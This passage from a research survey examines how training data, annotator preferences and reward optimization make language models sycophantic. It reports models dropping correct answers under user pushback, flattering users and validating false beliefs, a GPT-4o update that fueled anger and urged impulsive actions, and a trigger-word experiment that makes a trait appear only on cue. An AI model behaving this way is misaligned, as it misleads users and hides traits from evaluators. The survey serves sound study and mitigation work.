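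Kilcher and colleagues conclude that combining data sources can readily influence "the nature of the resulting model". Their scores support this for chat appeal and task performance, but they did not measure traits. The two versions differ in two ways, because one dataset kept only the best-ranked conversations and the other added outside material. The only evidence about character is anecdotes from users, who told the project that its models sounded less robotic and more human than commercial ones. That would be surprising if the volunteers' data had simply selected or copied ChatGPT's character.

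### The same questions in different characters

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, kept the users' questions fixed and changed the character of the replies. They had a language model answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance under an instruction that described an evil character, a sycophantic one, or one that confidently makes things up. They then fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, on the answers.

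To measure a trait, they had GPT-4.1 mini rate each reply from 0 to 100. They did not take a single rating, but averaged over all the ratings the judge considered possible:

$$\text{trait score} = \frac{\sum_{s=0}^{100} s\,p_s}{\sum_{s=0}^{100} p_s}$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability the judge assigns to rating $s$. If the probability is split evenly between 60 and 80, the score is 70.

The traits spread beyond the topics in the training data. A model trained on sycophantic answers in one field also deferred excessively to users in the other fields. Sycophancy and fabrication appeared more strongly than evil. Su and colleagues also trained models on incorrect advice that had no character behind it. Those models expressed almost no wish to harm anyone, but their scores on a knowledge test fell. Training on the evil character's answers barely changed the knowledge scores.

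This fits the persona selection model, in which a training reply is evidence about who is speaking. It also supports the case for guidelines, since only a written description of the character distinguished the three sets of answers. The two explanations are compatible here because the instructions determine which character the replies show, and the model extends that character to new subjects.

Ordinary guidelines may have much weaker effects, because LAION never told its volunteers to be evil and a volunteer is likely to follow instructions less closely than a language model does. Both of Su and colleagues' starting models had also been trained as assistants, so the experiment shows how data changes an existing persona but not how a base model gets its first one.

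In a further test, they trained models on 500 examples in which a trigger word preceded the question and the answer showed the trait, and on 500 normal examples without the trigger. The trait appeared strongly when the trigger was present and stayed close to its usual level otherwise. A comparison of two datasets could therefore miss a difference in character if the test questions lacked the right cue.

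### The same replies with the labels reversed

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment on preference data in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They started with OLMo 3, whose developers had published its training data. In about half of its preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred reply and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected reply. Nobody had judged these replies; the large model's were assumed to be better.

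The researchers chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed. The researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. OLMo 3 did so about 12% of the time before preference training and 35% after training on these pairs. They then reversed the labels, so that the small model's replies counted as preferred. The prompts, replies and starting model stayed the same, but the new model switched only 0.6% of the time.

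Qwen3-32B itself gives way to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B does. A short calculation shows how preference training could pass this on. Suppose a pair contains one reply from the preferred writer $C$ and one from the rejected writer $R$, and that $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the chances of each writing reply $y$ to the prompt. The probability that $y_1$ is the preferred one is then

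$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with $\ln(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. Training therefore rewards anything the preferred writer does more often than the rejected one, whether or not anyone wanted to reward it.

If this is right, the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving way should predict how often the trained model gives way. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on replies from different pairs of writers, and the logarithm of that ratio explained 76% of the variation among the models. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone, as demonstrations, produced less than half the increase, so much of the effect came from the contrast with the rejected replies.

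The calculation does not explain everything, because it concerns replies to the training prompts, which contain almost no arguments with users. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and in none of those did the assistant wrongly give in. When one of the two replies endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The trained model somehow generalized from ordinary answers to a habit they did not display. It may have come to resemble the large model in general, including in how that model handles objections.

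No person or judge preferred agreement in these pairs, yet training on them still produced it, so this trait can arise without annotators favoring it. Similarly, if human annotators regularly choose a stronger model's replies because the answers are better, the resulting assistant might also acquire that model's unrelated habits. An audit of which features predict annotators' choices would miss a habit that never appears in the replies they compared.

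### One training run, stage by stage

Open models also let researchers test the same assistant before and after training on each type of data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* for OLMo 3 and two other models with published training recipes, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. They tested whether a model abandoned a correct math or medical answer when a user disputed it, and whether it sided with the user's stated opinions. They also measured how often its personal advice validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. The table shows scores after training on demonstrations and then after training on preference data, along with Blank and colleagues' results.

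| Sycophancy test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer (Yang and colleagues) | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates, avoids or accepts in personal advice (Yang and colleagues) | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |
| Abandons a correct multiple-choice answer (Blank and colleagues) | – | 12% → 32% | Slight decrease |

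Yang and colleagues found that preference data raised only four of their nine scores, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after training on demonstrations. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage they describe as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They conclude that developers' choice of demonstrations probably matters more than preference training.

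Both studies found that preference training made OLMo 3 abandon correct answers more often and Tülu 3 less often, but Blank and colleagues found a much larger increase for OLMo 3. The size of the change probably depends on the test. Yang and colleagues' simulated users offered arguments and citations, and OLMo 3 already gave way to them 60.5% of the time before preference training. Blank and colleagues' users mostly just objected, which left more room for an increase.

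The difference between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 may come from which models wrote the replies in their training data. Tülu 3's preference pairs came from a varied pool of models, with GPT choosing between their replies. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but replaced those replies with ones from the two Qwen models, the resulting model gave way more than twice as often. Generalizing from either model to all preference training is therefore risky.

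Yang and colleagues acknowledge another weak point in their case against blaming preferences. Many of the demonstrations came from chatbots that companies had already trained on preference data, so the demonstrations may still indirectly reflect annotators' choices.

Models trained on different data can also differ in ways that an average score hides. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 saved versions. They gave each model a short moral story, inserted a verdict as though the model had already given it, and then had a user disagree. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Hermes 3 and Meta's own chat model were both trained from the base model Llama 3.1 8B. The user's disagreement raised the chance of dropping the verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only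 from 49% to 60% for Meta's model.

Huang and Cai tested how well another version of a model predicts which of 240 stories the finished model will give way on. Some of that is predictable from the stories on which a model changes its verdict without any pressure, so they measured the improvement beyond this:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error using unpressured answers and responses to pressure}}{\text{error using unpressured answers alone}}$$

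For Tülu 3 8B, the version saved after its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while the best model trained from the same base by another route removed 19%. So the base model has little effect on when an assistant gives way, even though some form of sycophancy is often present before chat training. This is evidence against a simple version of the third explanation, in which different datasets select the same ready-made character.

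Huang and Cai caution that the training data, the methods and the length of training all changed together. Their margins of error also account only for the choice of stories, not for variation between training runs. Two models trained by the same developer on the same data might also give way on different stories, and without comparing such models, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the data.

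### Screening a dataset before training

Training a model on every candidate dataset is expensive, so researchers also try to predict a dataset's effect from the text alone. One method uses a persona vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Yang and colleagues found a direction for sycophancy by comparing activity when a model chose the answer that matched a user's stated opinion with activity when it chose the other answer. They then scored each training reply $x$ as

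$$s(x) = (\bar{a}(x) - \mu)\cdot\hat{v}$$

where $\bar{a}(x)$ is the average activity while the model reads the reply, $\mu$ is the average over all the training data they sampled, and $\hat{v}$ is the sycophancy direction. A positive score means that the reply points further in that direction than average.

Human-written datasets did well. OpenAssistant scored −0.016 in OLMo 3 and −0.020 in Tülu 3, where its score was the lowest of 19 demonstration datasets. No Robots scored −0.012. LAION's guidelines for OpenAssistant had no rule favoring praise or agreement, so we would expect a low score.

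However, there are good reasons to doubt that these scores measure flattery. The highest-scoring demonstrations in both models were math word problems, such as one in which a Mr. Johnson takes his children to the pool. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring text tends to contain named people and cheerful words like "glad" and "fun". Human-written Reddit replies scored about −0.14, far below every demonstration dataset in Tülu 3, which suggests that human prose may score low because of its style.

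The direction also failed a different check in each model. Adding it to Tülu 3's activity raised a judge's sycophancy rating of the model's replies from 21.5 to 41.8 out of 100, but Tülu 3's ranking of datasets had almost no relation to its base model's ranking. In OLMo 3 the two rankings agreed closely, but adding the direction at the layer used for scoring raised the sycophancy rating only from 27.2 to 28.0. Yang and colleagues also did not retrain the models without the high-scoring datasets, so it is unknown whether removing them would have reduced sycophancy.

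Blank and colleagues measured how OLMo 3's activity changed during preference training, then removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that pushed it in the same direction. This had little effect on how often the model gave way, although earlier researchers had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior by removing 30,000 examples. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough for the model to reach its full rate of giving way, so a developer could delete over 70% of the data and still have the problem. Screening may work when a few examples produce a trait, but here nearly all the pairs seem to have contributed slightly.

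### An experiment that would separate the causes

Comparing existing datasets cannot show why the models trained on them differ, because the datasets differ in nearly everything. Volunteers wrote OpenAssistant under detailed guidelines, while a company's employees wrote Dolly under short ones. OpenAssistant also has more than twice as many examples, with replies more than twice as long and prompts less than a third as long. Any of these differences could explain a difference in the models' manner.

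A better experiment would start with one base model and one set of prompts. The researchers would recruit two groups of annotators with different backgrounds and randomly assign half of each group to guidelines A and half to guidelines B. This would produce four sets of replies and four models. If $T_{A1}$ is how often a trait appears in the model trained on group 1's replies under guidelines A, then

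$$\text{effect of guidelines} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(T_{A1} - T_{B1}) + (T_{A2} - T_{B2})\big]$$

$$\text{effect of annotators} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(T_{A1} - T_{A2}) + (T_{B1} - T_{B2})\big]$$

Suppose the models trained on annotator group 1's replies add caveats to 60% of their answers under guidelines A and 25% under guidelines B, and group 2's models add them to 50% and 15%. Changing the guidelines then makes a difference of 35 points, and changing the annotators makes a difference of 10. A trait that appears in all four models but in none of the annotators' replies would be evidence that the base model already had it. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would test this further.

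The researchers would also need to train each model several times to see how much its traits vary by chance, and either keep the replies the same length or count traits per hundred words. They would have to supervise the writing, because Veselovsky and colleagues found that telling workers not to use chatbots only partly stops them. LIMA's results suggest that 1,000 examples are enough to give a model a recognizable manner, so about 4,000 replies could be enough for four sets, roughly a quarter of what Databricks employees wrote for Dolly.

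None of the comparisons above does this with people. Su and colleagues changed the instructions but had a model do the writing, as did Kutasov and colleagues in their work on Claude's constitution. Blank and colleagues changed the writers, which were also models. MultiPref had experts and non-experts judge the same replies, but Findeis and colleagues analyzed those judgments without training a chat model on each group's set. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment with human annotators, since a company with its own annotators and unpublished guidelines could have done so privately.

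## Whether annotators reward flattery

Blank and colleagues found that a model can learn to give way to users even when no person has judged its training replies. The usual explanation of sycophancy, however, is that people enjoy agreement, so annotators choose agreeable replies, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the chat model learns to agree. Researchers disagree about whether annotators do prefer agreeable replies, and about how strong that preference must be to affect the chat model.

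### The standard account

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the best-known case for this explanation. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a famous poem, although they could name the right poet when asked. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%, often after giving a correct answer.

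The developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers turned to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker data. They took 15,000 random pairs of replies from its helpfulness conversations and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from all the features at once:

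$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Because every feature is in the same equation, $\alpha_i$ estimates the effect of feature $i$ with the others held constant. The method also assumes that each effect is probably close to zero, which reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a real effect.

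The equation predicted 71.3% of the choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so two replies that differed in only one feature would split the vote about 56 to 44 at most. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Crowdworkers also favored truthful replies. The standard account therefore rests on a mild preference for agreement, one of several preferences that crowdworkers showed.

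Sharma and colleagues next tested whether the reward model behind Claude 2 shared this preference. They used best-of-N sampling, in which an earlier Claude model wrote up to 32 replies to each prompt and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of replies grew, the selected reply less often adopted a user's wrong answer or repeated a wrong attribution. But the same reward model selected even less sycophantic replies when the researchers added an explicit request for truthfulness to the conversation. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

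In a last experiment, users stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. To get persuasive replies that agreed with the user, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

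The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because it comes from comparing a polished argument with a correction that gives no reasons. The crowdworkers' errors are also ambiguous. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so they may have chosen the wrong reply because it convinced them rather than because it would please the user.

### Agreement the user deserves

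A reply that matches the user's beliefs is sycophantic only if those beliefs need correcting. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement without separating correct beliefs from mistaken ones, so their result could partly reflect crowdworkers rewarding the assistant for agreeing with users who were right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a grader at Meta to separate the two cases. A language model first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, with separate labels for matters of faith or values and for personal experiences nobody else can check. It then rates the agreeability of the assistant's response on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). A response counts as inappropriate agreement when it fails to challenge a claim that warrants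 correction.

They applied the grader to 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which annotators preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last row shows the same difference for inappropriate agreement.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
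| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
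| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preference data shows only a weak preference for validation, concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, and that this undermines the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

HH-RLHF supports them fairly well, since its gap shrinks from 14.5 points on valid factual claims to 3.4 on invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena does not, because its gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims is 23.4 points, well above its gap on valid facts. A user who describes a quarrel unfairly and asks two anonymous models about it seems quite likely to vote for the one that takes their side.

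The user's attitude matters too. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, voters slightly favored the less agreeable reply, by 3.5 points. As the possible harm from wrongly agreeing rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, so a single taste for agreement can't explain both results.

Voters on Chatbot Arena also disliked unwarranted contradiction. When only one of the two replies wrongly challenged a sound claim, they chose the other 74% of the time. When only one agreed inappropriately, they chose it 55% of the time. Much of the apparent reward for flattery may therefore be a penalty for unwarranted contradiction. A reward model that cannot distinguish sound claims from unsound ones could still learn from these votes to give lower scores to replies that contradict users.

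### How far to trust the grader

These results depend on a language model to judge what users claimed and whether the claims were right. To check this grader, three of the researchers labeled 299 replies for inappropriate agreement and finalized their labels after discussing disagreements. The grader matched the majority label on 92% of the replies. In the other 24, it flagged inappropriate agreement where most of the researchers did not. It also matched expert labels on 93% of 99 further examples.

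The grader did well on a yes-or-no question about a single reply, but the main finding depends on a harder judgment about which of two replies is more agreeable. The grader's remaining mistakes were mostly confusions between neighboring steps on the scale. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models grade pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the three graders agreed only modestly about which reply was more agreeable. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.29 to 0.41. For inappropriate agreement, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. The main grader flagged 42% of replies, while the more reluctant of the other two flagged only 31%.

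Still, the overall gap was positive in every dataset with all three graders, at 7 to 11 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 points for Community Alignment. If a grader's mistakes are unrelated to which reply annotators chose, they shrink the measured gap, so the real preference for agreement could be somewhat stronger than the table suggests. But if a grader counts warmth or thoroughness as agreement, part of the gap reflects those qualities instead.

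### What a small preference can do

The gaps look small partly because the totals include pairs whose replies were equally agreeable. When the replies differed in agreeability, annotators chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The gap is larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena only because its replies differed more often. A reward model learns from the pairs that differ, so these percentages are a better guide than the gaps to what it will learn.

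In HH-RLHF, the odds in favor of the more agreeable reply were 35.5 to 24.9. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, a reward model that learned only this would score agreeable replies higher by

$$\ln\frac{35.5}{24.9} \approx 0.35$$

The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of an agreeable reply by $e^{0.35/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. How often the ideal policy agrees therefore depends heavily on $\beta$ and on how often the reference model agreed.

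| $\beta$ | Agreeable replies, starting from 50% | Agreeable replies, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 79% |

The gap in inappropriate agreement is only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, but the same arithmetic makes it less reassuring. The gap is small because in 85% of pairs, both replies or neither agreed inappropriately. In the rest, only one reply did, and annotators preferred it in 8.8% of all pairs and rejected it in 6.4%, a reward difference of 0.32. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that difference is enough to raise inappropriate agreement from 50% to 96%. In Community Alignment, the two shares are 6.6% and 6.5%, so training has almost no preference to amplify.

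These figures illustrate what could happen and don't predict any particular model's behavior. They assume that training reaches its ideal result and that the reward model scores all replies equally except for a fixed bonus for agreement. They also treat a raw association as the effect of agreement, although agreeable replies may win because they are more useful. Sharma and colleagues' regression offers a partial check because it controlled for 22 other features. If agreement had the full six-point effect they found for their strongest features, the reward difference would be 0.24, and agreeable replies would still rise from 50% to 92% with $\beta$ at 0.1.

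### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition under which this happens. Suppose a user's message implies a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. Their $\beta$ runs the other way, with larger values for stronger optimization. With $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, their theorem is

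$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The left side is the change in how often the model endorses the false belief. The right side contains a covariance, computed over replies the reference model would write, which is positive when replies that endorse the belief tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$.

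The proof starts from the ideal policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$. The ideal policy's rate of agreement is therefore the reference model's average of $A\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the reference model's rate of agreement leaves the average of the product minus the product of the averages, all divided by $Z$. The numerator is the covariance of $A$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model.

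If the reference model agrees with probability $p$, the change can also be written as

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the average among the rest. In the HH-RLHF example with $p$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, $m_1$ is 34.7, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 17.8. The change is then 47 points, which takes the model from 50% to 97%. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a model that almost never endorses false beliefs, so preference training usually has little to amplify in such a model.

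When optimization is weak, only the average rewards matter, and agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average. Strong optimization favors the highest-scoring replies, which can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 95% of flattering replies score −0.5 and the remaining 5%, which are unusually charming, score 2. Flattery scores worse on average, and with $\beta$ at 1 it falls slightly, from 50% to 49%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 strengthens the optimization, and flattery rises to 75%, mostly the charming kind, although a developer who checked only the average scores would expect it to fall.

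Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward back to the annotators. For each pair in which one reply agrees with the false belief and the other does not, they took the log-odds of annotators choosing the agreeing reply, then averaged these values. If the Bradley-Terry model can represent the annotators' preferences exactly, agreeing replies get a higher average reward if and only if this average is positive. Pooling the votes can give the wrong answer. If annotators choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. Yet the average log-odds is −0.09, because the few strong rejections outweigh the many mild preferences. The reward difference of 0.35 for HH-RLHF comes from pooled votes, so it could hide such a pattern.

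The researchers also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the chat model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies made a chat model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

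So reward models favored correction on most of these factual questions, and optimization then worked against flattery. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy rise and others fall under the same reward model. The theorem explains how preference training can change sycophancy, but whether a model becomes more sycophantic overall depends on which questions developers train on.

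Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from rising. In the HH-RLHF example the penalty would be 0.35, equal to the bonus that annotators had given. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The hard part is building a detector that recognizes when a user is wrong and when a reply endorses the error, even tactfully.

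### Users as judges

People may be more inclined to reward flattery when they are the ones receiving it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies, because that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief behind the prompt. The 23.4-point gap on Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions, fits this conjecture. But annotators for Community Alignment also started their own conversations, and the gap there on the same kind of claim was slightly negative. They compared four replies from one model in a study about values, which may have made them more critical.

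Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, directly tested how people react to sycophancy. In one experiment, the researchers assigned 800 participants to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, and each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with it over eight rounds. In another, 804 participants read a single reply to someone else's dilemma and answered as if the dilemma were theirs. In both experiments, people who got the sycophantic version rated its quality about 9% higher. They also trusted it more and were more willing to return to it, although it left them more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

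This is good evidence that validation raises ratings, because the researchers controlled which version each person got. The two experiments had similar results, which suggests that the effect does not depend on having a personal stake. However, no participant compared the two versions. Someone who sees a flattering reply beside a frank one may notice what the flattering one leaves out, so annotators may favor flattery more when they rate single replies than when they choose between two.

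ChatGPT collects ratings from its users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

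Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy under control. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it after users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Users' approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release the model.

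Changing the balance between two rewards can have this effect even if neither reward changes. Suppose the main reward lowers a flattering reply's score by 0.3 and the users' ratings raise it by 0.5. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, flattery lowers the score by 0.14, and an ideal policy that started out flattering half the time would flatter 20% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1. If the ratings make up half the total, flattery raises the score by 0.10, and the policy would flatter 73% of the time. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's explanation doesn't include the weights.

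The episode suggests a distinction between kinds of human feedback, though it is often cited as proof that human feedback in general breeds flattery. Ordinary users, who had no guidelines, supplied the new signal, while OpenAI's existing signal had restrained sycophancy. If the existing signal drew on instructed annotators, as the company's earlier reward models did, their judgments helped restrain sycophancy. OpenAI is the only source for what went wrong in its training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine its training techniques and to steer the model away from sycophancy in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation.

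### Flattery without human judges

Replacing annotators with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to flatter, because someone still has to specify what the model should reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but Claude's rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and its rubric for supportiveness penalized challenging the user's position.

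For each of 20 values, one small Llama model was trained with a judge that emphasized the value and another with a judge that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for the others, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was 0.3 points after ten steps and grew throughout training. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points. Emphasizing the value increased inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

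But the researchers had searched for these values, starting from about 3,600 and keeping those that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. A model trained under a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so emphasizing even the selected values added only about two points. The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can reward flattery, which supports the view that guidelines shape a model's character. It also suggests that few instructions do so by accident, or at least that the effect on this small model was modest.

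Information about the user had a larger effect, even without training. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages that each contained a questionable claim, written to suit an invented user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long, unrelated conversation about science and coding slightly reduced agreement. Real users reveal themselves less clearly than invented ones, so a real product's memory feature would probably have a weaker effect.

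These causes can't be ranked by their size in points, because the figures measure different things. The 6.97 and 2.95 are changes in how often models agreed inappropriately, whereas the 2.3 for HH-RLHF is a difference between replies in a dataset, and nobody in this study trained a model on that dataset to measure its effect. The causes also act together, because a profile can only bring out a tendency that training has left in the model. Without any profile, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. That spread is much larger than the effect of any profile or rubric, and since every model got the same messages, it must come from how their developers built and trained them.

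### Before and after chat training

If annotators' preferences made models sycophantic, chat models should give way to users more than the base models they came from. In the abstract of *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) report that alignment tuning "amplifies sycophantic behavior". They tested models in five-turn conversations in which a simulated user kept pressing. In one scenario, the model had to defend a position in a debate. In the others, the user's questions assumed a stereotype or a false claim. The table gives the result for each base model, then for its chat version, and higher numbers mean more resistance.

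| Model | Kept its debate position after one objection | Turns before accepting a stereotype | Turns before accepting a false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71% → 15% | 1.33 → 0.72 | 1.65 → 1.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% → 98% | 1.41 → 1.14 | 2.12 → 2.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% → 100% | 1.77 → 1.32 | 2.15 → 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% → 45% | 1.53 → 0.85 | 1.59 → 1.45 |
| Llama 70B (3.1 base, 3.3 chat) | 100% → 99% | 1.99 → 1.39 | 2.40 → 1.90 |
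| Gemma 2 9B | 92% → 86% | 1.17 → 2.36 | 1.51 → 1.86 |

The results are more mixed than the abstract implies. Chat training weakened resistance to stereotypes in five of the six models but roughly doubled it in Gemma. Four of the six got better at rejecting false facts, though Hong and colleagues see no clear trend there. In the debates, only the two smallest Qwen and Llama models changed greatly.

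The debate figures may also make the base models look more resistant than they were. The base models tended to repeat the same text from the second turn onward, and a model that repeats itself keeps its position without resisting the other side's arguments. To get the base models to hold a conversation, the researchers had to show each one sample dialogues, some of which had an assistant keeping its position, whereas the chat models got a one-line instruction to be helpful.

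Lack of knowledge explains only part of the models' failures to correct users. When a model had let a false fact pass, the researchers asked it directly whether the fact was true. It correctly answered that the fact was false between 51% and 75% of the time, depending on the model.

A clear difference in sycophancy between base and chat models would not show that annotators' choices caused it, because chat training includes demonstrations as well as preferences. In the three open models that Yang and colleagues tracked through each stage of training, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began.

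## Hedging, confidence and neutrality

Hedging is a better test than flattery of whether guidelines or annotators' tastes set a model's character, because the two conflict over it. LAION required caveats and second viewpoints from OpenAssistant's volunteers, and Anthropic asked for humility. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI instructed its contractors to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Yet annotators choosing between replies tend to pick the one that sounds sure. Models should therefore hedge a lot if guidelines matter more, and very little if tastes do.

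Hedging can mean expressing uncertainty about a fact, adding a safety caveat such as advice to see a doctor, or declining to take sides on a disputed question. Researchers have studied the first far more than the second.

### How annotators treat uncertain replies

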